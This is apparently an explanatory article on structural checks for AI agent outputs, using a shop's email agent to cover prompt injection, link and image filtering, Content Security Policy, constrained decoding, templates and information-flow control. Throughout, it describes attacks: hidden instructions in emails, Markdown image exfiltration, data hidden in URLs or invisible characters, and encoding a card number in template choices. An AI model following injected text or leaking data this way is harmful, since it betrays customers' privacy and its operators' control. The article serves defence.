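# Structural checks on AI agent outputs: format validation and the blocking of links, attachments and scripts

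## What a structural check is and where it sits

A structural check (some authors call it a syntactic check) uses ordinary code to examine the form and elements of an output without judging what it means. Suppose a shop at example.com uses an AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, to handle its customer email. The agent reads each message, looks up the order and drafts a reply, which an employee can edit and send. Before the draft goes any further, a short program can check whether it contains a link that leads outside example.com, an attachment, or a script (code that a browser would run), and whether the order number is eight digits long.

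A structural check can't determine whether the draft misleads the customer, because that depends on the shop's refund policy, what the customer asked and how an ordinary reader would take the wording. A person or another model has to judge that, which is a semantic check. A draft that promises refunds for 60 days when the shop allows 30 will pass any test for links, attachments and scripts, while an accurate draft that links to the courier's tracking page will fail the link test.

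Web developers use the words "syntactic" and "semantic" differently. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide on Mozilla's documentation site, uses "syntactic" for testing that a value is a number and "semantic" for testing that the number is in the permitted range. Code can perform both tests, so both are structural checks.

### Prompt injection

Anyone with an email address can write to the shop's agent, and the agent may do what they write. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The text need not be visible to people. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, mentions white text on a white background and non-printing characters, but adds that a plain text file works just as well.

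Attackers already use the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the security company Barracuda, in which one message carried both a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority.

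In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the model can't just ignore such text. He compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by keeping the command and the user's text apart, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because the developer's instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training the model to favour its instructions, or marking the email as untrusted, reduces the risk. David C doubts that anything will remove it, and wants designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system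 can do.

A structural check can stop an attack even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. An email may well get the model to put an outside link in a draft, but the program that compares the link's domain with a list doesn't interpret the email, so no wording in the email can change the result. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which can guarantee that a particular attack fails even when the system includes a language model.

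But the guarantee covers only the kinds of link that the program recognises, on the routes where the program runs, and only as long as the agent can't edit the list. It doesn't block a false refund promise that the email led the model to make.

### How a reply can carry data out

The shop's agent can look up names, addresses and order histories. Exfiltration means sending such private data to someone not entitled to it, and an ordinary web address is enough to do it.

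MDN's *What is a URL?* describes the parts of a web address. For a page on the shop's site, the scheme (`https`) gives the protocol, the domain (`www.example.com`) identifies the server, and the path (`/orders/status`) locates the page. The parameters (`?number=11824405`) give the server extra values, and the fragment (`#delivery`) is a bookmark within the page. The browser sends the server everything except the fragment in the request, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. So if an attacker can get a customer's details written into an address on the attacker's own server, the attacker can read them in the log, even if the server sends nothing back. Microsoft points out that the data can also be in a subdomain, the part before the main domain name, which a check that looks only at paths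 and parameters would miss.

Something still has to make the request, and the formatting of a model's output can trigger it. Models often write in Markdown, a light notation in which asterisks mark emphasis and brackets mark links. A converter turns the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages, and a renderer (the program that displays the output, such as a browser or a mail client) draws the result. A Markdown link becomes a clickable link, and in the simple case nothing happens until somebody clicks it. But a Markdown image becomes an HTML image element, which typically holds only the picture's address. The browser has to fetch the picture to draw the page, and it normally does so at once, without waiting for a click.

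An automatic fetch is a network request made without a click, and it can leak private data. An attacker tricks the model into writing an image whose address contains the data, and displaying the image sends the data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration. New cases keep appearing. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot in December 2026.

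Microsoft describes approval by a person as one defence. Copilot in Outlook can write an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. The shop's employee, who reads every draft, can likewise stop a bad email from going out, but this doesn't necessarily stop the fetch. If the shop's review screen loads the images in a draft, the request is sent when the employee opens the draft, before they have read it.

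Data can also leak without a link in the reply. An agent with a tool that writes to a public place can publish the data there. Less obviously, if an outsider can see whether the agent called a particular tool, the agent can leak one bit by calling it or not. Microsoft lists both routes, and checking the draft reply for links would not catch either one.

### Scripts and Content Security Policy

The shop's review screen is itself a web page that the employee is logged in to. If that page inserts a draft unaltered and the draft contains a script, the browser can run the script as though the shop's own developers had written it. According to IEEE's *Cross-site Scripting*, such a script can read the page's cookies (small stored records, some of which keep a user logged in), send requests with the user's authority and rewrite the page. This attack, called cross-site scripting, predates language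 models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) places it among the web weaknesses that language models can amplify. The paper maps "improper output handling", an entry in a standard list of language-model risks, to weaknesses in which a program executes what it should have treated as text.

By default, a browser will download and run any code a page requests, whatever the source (Medley and West, *Content security policy*). A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a list, sent with a web page, of the sources from which the browser may load or run content. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2021), a draft of the official standard, describes it as a way for developers to control what a page can fetch or execute. The policy has separate entries for images, scripts, fonts, frames and other types of content. If the shop's review screen permits images only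 from example.com, the browser refuses to load a picture from anywhere else, so the data in the picture's address is not sent.

Scripts written directly into the page are awkward for a list of sources, since they have no outside source to look up. Medley and West explain that CSP therefore bans these inline scripts, unless the developer makes an exception. (Removing and isolating scripts is a larger subject, especially where the model's job is to write web pages.)

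A restriction on image sources doesn't stop the employee from clicking a link. The policy also applies only to the page. Once the shop sends the reply, the customer's mail client displays it under its own rules, which the shop can't control.

### Where the check can run

The earliest place for a structural check is during text generation. The model produces one token at a time, and at each step the software running it can exclude any token that would break the required format. The shop might require every output to be a record with an order number, a category from a list of five and a message. Every output will then have that format unless the model stops partway through. But the message is still free text, so it can contain an outside link unless the format also excludes links.

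A check can also run when the agent sends its output or passes it to a tool. The draft is complete by then, so code can extract every link, recipient and attachment and compare each with what the shop permits. For an outgoing email, this is the last point the shop controls. It is difficult to cover every outbound path. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business on filtering sensitive data, includes messages to other agents, writes to memory and audit logs among these paths, along with replies to users, and calls for masking or blocking on all of them. It also warns against asking the model to censor itself instead of enforcing a filter, because any private data the model repeats from a retrieved document would then get out.

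The last place for a check is the display. A sanitizer, which is code that removes or neutralises dangerous elements in text or HTML, can run just before the renderer, and a CSP also takes effect here. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google as saying that the Markdown sanitizer in its Gemini assistant identifies external image addresses and won't render them. A check this late works close to what the browser will draw, so the check and the renderer are less likely to differ in what they treat as an image, but such a check protects only one display.

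The shop therefore probably needs more than one checkpoint. A link check that runs only at sending is too late to stop an image from loading on the review screen. A strict review screen doesn't protect the customer, whose mail client may load everything.

### What happens to a draft that fails

The simplest response is for the shop to reject the draft and either ask the model for another or pass the email to a person. Nothing doubtful reaches the customer, but the customer waits, and a single stray link is enough to get the whole reply discarded. An attacker who can make the model add links can also use this to delay replies.

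Redaction removes or replaces the forbidden element and lets the rest of the output through. The customer gets an answer with "link removed" where the link to the tracking page should have been. This makes ordinary mistakes less disruptive, though it can leave a sentence that makes no sense ("follow the steps at link removed"). The program also has to find the whole element, because if it recognises only part of an unusual link, the remainder may still work.

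Escaping makes the browser display an element as text instead of acting on it. HTML marks the start of an element with a less-than sign, and escaping replaces that sign with a code that the browser only displays as a less-than sign. If the draft contains a script, the employee sees a few lines of odd-looking text. IEEE places this step at the point where untrusted data enters the page, and the right encoding depends on where in the page the data lands. Escaping loses no information, so an employee can still see what the model wrote. However, an escaped web address also remains readable, so a person can copy it, and a mail client further along may turn it back into a link.

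### Allowlists, denylists and false rejections

Whatever the response, the program needs a rule for what to forbid. An allowlist names the permitted items and refuses everything else. A denylist names the forbidden items and permits everything else, including anything the programmer didn't think of. MDN recommends allowlists in most cases, and gives the example of a number that must lie between zero and ten. The allowlist version of the code accepts a value if it is at least zero and at most ten, and otherwise refuses it. The denylist version refuses a value if it is below zero or above ten, and otherwise accepts it. The two versions agree on numbers, but only the denylist version accepts the word "seven", because in JavaScript, the language of the example, a word like that is neither below zero nor above ten.

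The same goes for links. A denylist of known malicious domains misses a domain registered this morning, while an allowlist containing only example.com blocks it. Denylists of phrases are even less effective. David C cautions against filtering what the model reads for known attack wordings, since there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction.

Allowlists can also cause false rejections, where a legitimate output is blocked or altered. The shop's customers need the courier's tracking page, and some need a manufacturer's manual, but a list that holds only example.com blocks both. AWS says that when filter rules are too broad, users tend to lose trust and teams tend to weaken the rules or switch them off. OpenAI worries that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

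One fix is to add the courier's domain to the list, but this allows every address on that domain, including any that redirects to another site. OpenAI gives such redirects as one reason a list of trusted sites is not a complete solution. It also notes that people visit more than a handful of well-known sites. This second problem is much milder for a support desk, which mostly knows where it sends its customers, than for an agent that browses the web for someone.

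The shop can find out what a rule would disrupt before enforcing it. In CSP's report-only mode, which Medley and West recommend to developers who are starting out, the browser loads everything as before and sends the developer a report of each item the policy would have blocked.

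## Requiring a fixed data format: JSON schemas and constrained decoding

An agent's output often goes to a program before any person reads it. The shop's software might sort incoming emails using the agent's reports on them, which works only if every report has the same format. Developers usually ask for JSON, a text notation that pairs field names with values. A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the types and values allowed for each. The shop's schema could require two fields: `category`, which must be `refund`, `return` or `other`, and `items`, a whole number from 1 to 20. The output `{"category":"refund","items":2}` satisfies this schema.

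### Two ways to enforce a schema

The simpler way to get a fixed format is to let the model write freely, run a validator on the result and ask again if it fails. This works with any model, and the validator can also check things a schema can't express, such as whether an order exists. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* argues that retries multiply the cost, add seconds or minutes, and may never succeed, though dottxt sells the alternative, constrained decoding.

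The alternative, constrained decoding, applies the schema while the model is writing. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set it out as a loop. The software works out which tokens can follow the text so far, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software discards the forbidden ones and picks from the rest. For the shop's schema, with simplified tokens and a fixed field order, the steps look like this:

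| Output so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"category":"` |
| `{"category":"` | `re`, `other` |
| `{"category":"re` | `fund`, `turn` |
| `{"category":"refund` | `","items":` |
| `{"category":"refund","items":` | `1` to `9` |
| `{"category":"refund","items":2` | `0`, `}` |
| `{"category":"refund","items":2}` | end of output |

After the 2, the model can write a 0 to make 20, or it can close the record. It can't write a 5, because 25 is over the limit.

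When the schema allows only one continuation, an engine (a program that applies the constraints) can insert that text without running the model. Guidance, an engine that does this, took a median of 6.4 milliseconds per token on function-call schemas in Geng and colleagues' tests, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model. Two other engines, llama.cpp and Outlines, took about 30 milliseconds.

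Blocking a token also changes the probabilities of the others. If P(t) is the model's probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens, then each allowed token gets P(t)/Z and the rest get zero. Suppose a customer asks for a replacement, which the shop files under `other`. The model gives `re` a probability of 0.9, because "replacement" is its most likely answer, and gives `other` 0.1. After `re`, it gives `placement` 0.9, `fund` 0.06 and `turn` 0.04. The software blocks `placement`, so Z is 0.1, and the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The model can't go back and choose `other`, so the shop gets `refund` 54% of the time, `return` 36%, and the correct `other` only 10%.

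Retrying gives a different result. Free generation produces "replacement" 81% of the time, and the validator rejects it. The valid answers are `other` (10%), `refund` (5.4%) and `return` (3.6%), so repeated attempts end in `other` about 53% of the time. The shop needs about five attempts on average to get a valid answer. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) call token-by-token blocking myopic and describe algorithms that try to approximate the probabilities that retrying produces. A developer can avoid much of the trouble by listing the categories in the prompt, so that the model seldom starts to generate a forbidden word.

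### What the providers guarantee

According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the company's JSON mode ensures only that the output is valid JSON, so the shop could get a well-formed record with the wrong fields. OpenAI's newer feature, also called Structured Outputs, makes the output follow the developer's schema as well. Anthropic applies schemas both to replies and to the arguments that a model passes to a tool. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the example of a booking function that needs the number of passengers. The model might otherwise supply the word "two", but strict mode ensures that the function gets a number.

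OpenAI's 2024 launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported that a newer model using the feature scored 100% on the company's own test of complex schemas, while an older model scored less than 40%. The newer model had also been trained to follow schemas, so constrained decoding doesn't account for the whole difference.

OpenAI listed two exceptions to the guarantee at launch: the model may refuse an unsafe request, and the output may reach its length limit before the record is complete. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on a rarer exception, in which a confused model keeps writing technically valid output without ever closing the record.

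Providers also support only part of the JSON Schema language. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its service doesn't enforce limits on the length of a field, so a developer can't rely on such a limit to keep a text field short. Some agent frameworks don't constrain decoding at all. *ClaimDB* (2026) describes leading frameworks that only instruct the model to give its final answer through a predefined tool, an instruction the model can ignore. It therefore makes sense to validate output even when a provider promises to constrain it.

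### Measured conformance and coverage

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real projects, to test how many the engines could handle. Each open-source engine constrained the output of the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and had one attempt per schema, with up to 40 seconds to prepare the schema and 40 seconds to generate the output. A separate validator then checked the result. The table shows the share of schemas in three of the collections for which the output passed.

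| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 12% | 9% |

OpenAI scored low on the GitHub schemas because it rejected most of them. It accepted 13% of the medium-sized ones, and 92% of its outputs for those were valid. It accepted 9% of the largest, and all of its outputs for those were valid. These results are from early 2025 and a different model, so they aren't directly comparable with the other rows. Outlines mostly timed out.

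For a security check, an engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is worse than one that rejects the schema, because the developer at least knows about a rejection. Geng and colleagues call this partial enforcement under-constraining. They tested for it with the official JSON Schema test suite, which sorts its tests into 45 categories by feature. XGrammar allowed at least one invalid output in 38 categories, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. XGrammar also had the fewest schemas it couldn't process, so a developer who picked an engine for its wide support could easily have ended up with the weakest enforcement.

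In 2026, models still did not always produce output in the required format. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and found that constrained decoding raised the share of valid JSON from 65.0% to 96.2% and the share of valid LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, from 50.5% to 81.4%. Training can also make valid output more likely, but it does not guarantee it. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes SchemaBench, a set of about 40,000 schemas whose creators used a validator's results to train models.

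Newer benchmarks also score whether the values are correct. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested how well models extract data from documents. When the schema appeared only in the prompt, faults such as stray commas and cut-off records made up 39% of the errors. The researchers then repeated all 210 extractions with the providers' structured modes, which should prevent those faults. The providers rejected some of the schemas, and accuracy sometimes fell even when the JSON was valid. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) also measures both value accuracy and schema compliance.

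### Does a fixed format make answers worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that requiring a fixed format makes models perform worse, at least on reasoning tasks. They gave five models school mathematics problems, puzzles about shuffled objects, and a task that involved joining the last letters of names. JSON mode did worst in most cases. On the letters task, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put its answer before its reasoning, so it never worked the answer out first. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text or better, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

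In *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for dottxt, Kurt argued that the prompts weren't equivalent. One JSON prompt told the model to use "the tool" without describing any tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three tasks on one of the models, Llama-3-8B, with better prompts, and the structured answers scored slightly higher: 78% against 77% on mathematics, 77% against 73% on letters and 44% against 41% on objects.

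Dottxt has a commercial interest in that result, but others got similar ones. In *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, Castillo adjusted the prompts again and narrowly reversed the mathematics result, but still agreed with Kurt's overall conclusion for these tasks. Geng and colleagues found that Guidance improved scores by about three percentage points on all three tasks.

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On harder mathematics, science and logic questions, their six open-weight models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for the format. The structured answers also tended to be shorter, by a median of 162 tokens, which suggests that the models skipped some of their working. Letting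 a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call recovered most of the loss but used roughly twice as many tokens.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored the same or slightly lower when the prompt asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4 nano scored 59 points lower on mathematics when the software enforced XML, another data notation, because it filled the answer field with placeholders. This was the only collapse that enforcement caused in these models, and GPT-5.4 nano did not have this problem with JSON.

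The newest study, by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, covers eleven open models and comes down on the side of enforcement. With the same prompt and the same expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding. The paper also has a short proof for the final answer, taking the reasoning before it as given. If Y is the correct answer and Z₁ to Z_T are the totals of allowed probability at each step towards it, then

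P_constrained(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

No Z is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall. The proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer, so it would fail if the shop had left out `other`. The shop included it, and the software blocks nothing on the way to `other`, so its probability stays at 10%, which is consistent with the proof. The proof doesn't show that constrained decoding beats validating and retrying, which reached 53%.

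Differences in scoring probably explain part of why Lee and colleagues found slightly worse results with enforcement while Nguyen and colleagues found better ones. When an output was malformed, Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from it, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer they couldn't extract as wrong. The stricter scoring is more realistic for an agent whose output goes straight into a program. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from schemas that included knowledge of the task, such as the exact number of letters in the answer.

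The evidence now favours constrained decoding, provided the model can reason before it fills in the record. Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable benefit from constraining the reasoning itself. One such constraint, a fixed opening phrase, usually helped but lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

### What a valid record can still contain

A schema that requires a whole number of items will accept three even if the customer returned two. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that small models using constrained decoding no longer make structural errors but still make errors of meaning, to a degree that depends on the model's size.

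The gap matters more when the record triggers an action. Suppose the shop gives its agent a tool for sending email, with fields for the recipient and the message. The schema can require the recipient to be an email address, but the attacker's address would pass that check. The message is free text, so it could include another customer's order history.

The shop's software can build a schema for each conversation that permits only the customer's own address in the recipient field, or it can remove the field and fill in the address itself. Either way, an injected instruction can no longer redirect the email. The message is harder to restrict unless the shop replaces free text with an approved template.

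### Tools that trust their arguments

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a tool's schema is its only protection. The researchers first tested orchestration layers, the software that reads a model's output and runs the tool calls in it. They wrote a tool call and got the model to reproduce it, and the layer ran the call with their arguments. This worked on all six layers they tried. The layers treated a well-formed call as safe to run. In one test, which used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous tool, the model refused only after the tool had run.

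The researchers conclude that tools must treat every argument as untrusted. To see how many do, they tested 273 open-source servers that together offer models 3,405 tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They used ToFu, a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds software large numbers of unusual inputs to expose faults. ToFu tried values that fit each tool's schema but contradicted the tool's description.

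One webpage screenshot tool, for example, checked only that its argument was a well-formed address. When ToFu gave it the address of a file on the server's own disk, the tool returned a picture of the file. The tool should accept only `http` and `https` addresses and refuse any on the server's internal network.

After discarding false alarms and duplicates, the researchers had 253 bugs, which affected 343 tools on 118 servers.

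| What the tool did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Repeated dangerous input in its output without escaping it | 115 |
| Reached files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Let input insert false lines into a log | 58 |
| Made network requests to forbidden addresses | 7 |
| Sent out private data | 5 |
| Ran system commands contained in the input | 3 |
| Left a temporary file behind | 1 |

Unescaped output, the largest group, does harm mainly when a browser or another program acts on it. ToFu also passed its hostile values directly to the tools, so the count doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a model to send them. The count probably misses some bugs too, since many of the 3,405 tools never ran successfully, often because they needed an account or service the researchers didn't have.

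ToFu detects violations with 74 checks called sanitizers, a software-testing term for checks that report problems without removing anything. Some use runtime introspection, which records what the tool does while it runs, such as opening a file or contacting a server, and tests each event against a rule, for instance that every file lies inside the permitted folder. These work only in tools written in Python. Others are input contracts, which examine the argument passed to the tool. If a contract forbids internal network addresses and the tool accepts one without an error or a safe fallback, ToFu reports a violation. Input contracts don't require access to the tool's internals, so they also work for tools written in JavaScript. The remaining sanitizers check the tool's health, output and state for crashes, hangs, secrets in replies, and leftover files or processes.

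In ToFu, a language model reads each tool's description and chooses which optional sanitizers apply, but ordinary code decides whether a violation occurred. When the researchers ran only the sanitizers that are always on, ToFu found none of the roughly 100 candidate bugs involving files outside the permitted folder. When they turned on every sanitizer for every tool, the number of reports more than doubled, and over 90% of the reports were false on the tools that only this version flagged. A system command is an attack when sent to a screenshot tool but normal input for a tool that runs commands.

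## Emails built from approved templates

Even when a schema fixes an email's recipient, the message is usually free text. The shop can restrict the message too by having employees write the possible replies in advance as templates, which are fixed texts with gaps called slots. The refund template might be: "We have refunded order [order]. The money should reach your account by [date]."

The shop could use templates in two ways. In template picking, the agent only chooses which template to send, and the shop's software fills the slots from its own records. In slot filling, the agent also supplies the order number and the date, and the software checks each value before inserting it. The alternative to both is free writing, where the agent writes the whole email and code then searches it for links, attachments and other forbidden elements.

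### Template picking

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of template picking, called the action-selector pattern. The model responds to a request by choosing from a fixed list of actions. The paper's example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or point the customer to the settings for changing a password or payment details. The results of an action never go back to the model, so malicious text in those results can't steer it.

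The shop's agent has to read the customer's email before it can choose a template, and that email may contain a prompt injection. An attacker could then get the agent to send the wrong template, though not to write a new one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe such agents as immune to prompt injection, but they accept a similar risk in a case study of a furniture retailer, because every request on the approved list is presumably safe to carry out.

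A template that tells a customer a refund is on its way is safe to send only if the refund exists, so the shop's software should first check for the refund in the payment system.

### Typed slots

With slot filling, the agent's whole output for a refund email could be `{"template":"refund_sent","order":"11824405","date":"2026-12-14"}`. The software checks that the template is one of the shop's 20, that the order is one of this customer's eight, and that the date falls within the next 30 days. It then inserts the order number and date into the stored text. If the date slot accepted any text, the agent could put a false promise or a web address there.

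Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, measured how typed slots affect an agent that schedules meetings by email. They split the agent into two models. The first read the incoming emails but had no access to the user's calendar. It could pass on only a list of meeting times, each chosen from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The second could see the calendar and choose the reply, but it never saw the text of the emails.

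The researchers paired 200 simulated people and put a marker phrase in every calendar entry. In the attack, the other person's email asked for the user's calendar, and the researchers counted a leak if the marker appeared in any email the agent sent. An ordinary agent, in which one model did everything, leaked in 63% of the conversations, while the split agent leaked in none. With honest correspondents, the ordinary agent found a suitable time in 90% of cases and the split agent in 91%.

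An attacker can still learn from the split agent's replies when the user is free, because a scheduling agent has to reveal some of this information to do its job. The marker test didn't measure this disclosure.

### Assembling an email or checking a finished one

The shop's software can assemble the email from the template itself, or it can let the agent write the complete email and then compare it with the template. The second method is weaker.

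When trusted code assembles the email, the agent doesn't write the fixed words. If the agent writes the whole email and software compares it with the template, the software has to determine which characters belong to a slot and how much variation to allow elsewhere. If it allows none, it rejects an email for using a curly apostrophe where the template has a straight one. If it ignores formatting, it can accept an email whose visible words match the template but contain a link to an attacker's site.

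In India, businesses that send bulk SMS must register their templates with the telecom operators, which began checking each finished message against them on 8 March 2021. One-time passwords from banks stopped arriving, and the failures also affected railway bookings and vaccination sign-ups. The Free Press Journal's *Amid disruptions TRAI suspends new norms for commercial text messages* mentions estimates that 40% of such messages failed or arrived late.

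The regulator, TRAI, had the operators suspend the checks for a week and then run them without blocking anything. TRAI's *Press release on implementation of the Telecom Commercial Communications Customer Preference Regulations* (2021) gives the main causes of failure as unregistered templates, missing template IDs and text that didn't match the template. TRAI blamed careless senders and published a list of them that included several of the country's largest banks. The Quint reported that telemarketers alleged a change as small as a full stop was enough to get a message dropped. Blocking resumed on 1 April, when TRAI reported no major problems. If the operators had assembled the messages themselves, a misplaced full stop couldn't have caused a failure, because the senders wouldn't have supplied the punctuation.

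The system also let fraudulent messages through. TRAI (2025) reported that fraudsters had routinely put unregistered links, app downloads and callback numbers into the slots of approved templates. The operators couldn't detect this because they didn't know what each slot was for. To fix the problem, TRAI had ordered them in 2023 to limit the number of slots and forbid adjacent ones, but they had not done so by November 2025.

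TRAI's *Measures to curb misuse of Headers and Content Templates* (2025) requires senders to give every template slot a type, which the operators check.

| Type of slot | What the operator checks |
|---|---|
| Number | Contains only digits |
| Letters and numbers, such as a booking ID | Has at most 40 characters |
| Web link | Matches a link the sender has registered |
| App download link | Matches a link the sender has registered |
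| Callback number | Matches a number the sender has registered |
| Email address | Has the form of an email address |

For the first 60 days of checking, operators may deliver a message that fails and log the fault, but after that they must reject it. SMSGatewayHub, an SMS provider, told customers in its notice *TRAI Update 2026* that new templates would need typed slots from 15 January 2026.

Two of these types still allow wrong values. Any email address will pass, including a fraudster's, and a phone number consists only of digits, so it can go in a slot meant for an order number. The shop's own rule is stricter because it compares the order number with the customer's orders.

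WhatsApp builds messages from approved templates instead of comparing finished messages with them. A business first submits a template for automatic review. Once WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has approved it, the business sends only the template's name, its language and the values for its slots. Meta's *Template fundamentals* explains that WhatsApp replaces the slots with those values, so the business can't change the fixed words when it sends the message.

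The slots can hold ordinary text. In one of Meta's examples, a business submits a sample order number with only digits and a hyphen for review, then sends a customer an order number that also contains letters. The sample evidently doesn't restrict the type of value sent later, so a shop that connects an agent to WhatsApp should check the values itself. Meta collects complaints after delivery and can pause or disable a template that customers keep reporting.

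WhatsApp requires templates only for messages sent outside the customer service window, which lasts 24 hours, according to Telnyx's *WhatsApp Message Templates Guide*. A business can reply without a template to a customer who has just contacted it. The shop's agent would mostly be answering such customers, so the shop would have to require templates itself.

Templates also offer little protection if the wrong people can send them. The Hindi news outlet Jagran (2026) reports that cyber police in the Indian state of Telangana filed a case in October against three telemarketing firms. The police allege that they misused financial companies' registered sender names and templates to send fraudulent messages.

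### How much a refund email can carry

An attacker who can't put any words into an email might still extract data through the agent's choices. For example, an injection could cause the agent to look up another customer's card number and encode it in the templates and dates it picks. The attacker, posing as a customer, would receive ordinary-looking emails and decode the number from them.

The number of possible emails limits how much the agent's choice of email can reveal. With 20 templates, 8 orders and 30 dates, the agent can produce 20 × 8 × 30 = 4,800 different emails. Each email can therefore carry at most log₂ 4,800, or about 12 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives the general rule that the capacity of a noiseless channel is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs it can reach. The limit holds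 however badly the model behaves, because the code that enforces it runs after the model.

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits, slightly more than one email can carry. A 16-digit card number needs about 53 bits, so it takes five emails. If the shop allows three of these emails per customer per day, an attacker with one account gets at most about 37 bits a day and needs two days to get the card number.

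Now suppose the shop adds a personal note of 300 characters to the template. ASCII has 95 printable characters, including the space, so the note can hold at most about 1,970 bits (300 × log₂ 95), roughly 160 times as much as the rest of the email. The attacker no longer needs a code, because the note can contain the card number in plain digits.

| What the agent supplies | Possible emails | Bits |
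|---|---|---|
| Template | 20 | 4.3 |
| Template and order | 160 | 7.3 |
| Template, order and date | 4,800 | 12.2 |
| Template, order, date and a 300-character note | 4,800 × 95³⁰⁰ | about 1,980 |

The note can carry even more data if it accepts every character in Unicode, the standard that covers the world's writing systems. Unicode has over 150,000 characters, so a 300-character note can hold more than 5,000 bits. Some of these characters are invisible, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injected assistant could use non-printing characters to hide data in an email that a person then reviews and approves. A shop that keeps the note should therefore at least restrict it to the printable characters its customers need.

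*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) turns the same idea into a security rule. It ranks data types by how much information they can hold, from least to most: true-or-false values, fixed lists and free text. A developer can then let the agent use a true-or-false answer drawn from a suspicious document where using the document's text would be too dangerous.

The 12-bit figure covers only the contents of one email. If the agent also decides whether and when to send it, an attacker can use those choices to carry data too. An attacker who controls several accounts would multiply the daily limit.

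The number of bits also does not measure the harm. If a clinic used such an agent, a single bit could reveal whether someone is a patient there. Unless the software checks the payment record, the agent can use one of the 4,800 permitted emails to state falsely that the shop has paid a refund.

### Checking the recipient

The calculation assumes that the software decides who gets the email. If the agent could choose among 1,000 customers, the choice would add only about 10 bits, but the agent could send one customer's order details to another.

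The software should address replies to the email address on the customer's account, because the sender of an email can direct replies somewhere else. The same rule has to cover the copy and blind-copy fields. Some mail programs treat a line break in the subject as the start of a new field, which could add a hidden recipient, so any template slot in the subject line should reject line breaks.

An agent that also writes to couriers and suppliers needs an allowlist of complete addresses. The shop should know who receives mail sent to each one, since an approved address may belong to a mailing list or forward its mail elsewhere. An allowlist also doesn't check what an email contains, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a courier the customer's payment history along with the delivery address the courier needs.

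Information-flow control deals with this by labelling the data. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a version in which each item carries a list of the people allowed to read it, and anything derived from two items may go only to people on both lists. Suppose the customer, the courier and the staff may read the shop's delivery record, but only the customer and the staff may read the payment record. An email that draws on both records can go to the customer or the staff, but the software will refuse to send it to the courier. This is still a structural check, because the code compares lists of names without interpreting the email.

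The labels can block harmless emails. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* explains that once a model has inspected an item, the item's label applies to the whole conversation. If the shop's agent reads a staff-only note about suspected fraud, it can no longer write to the customer in that conversation, even about something else. The shop can avoid some of these blocks by giving the note to a separate model that returns only a yes or no.

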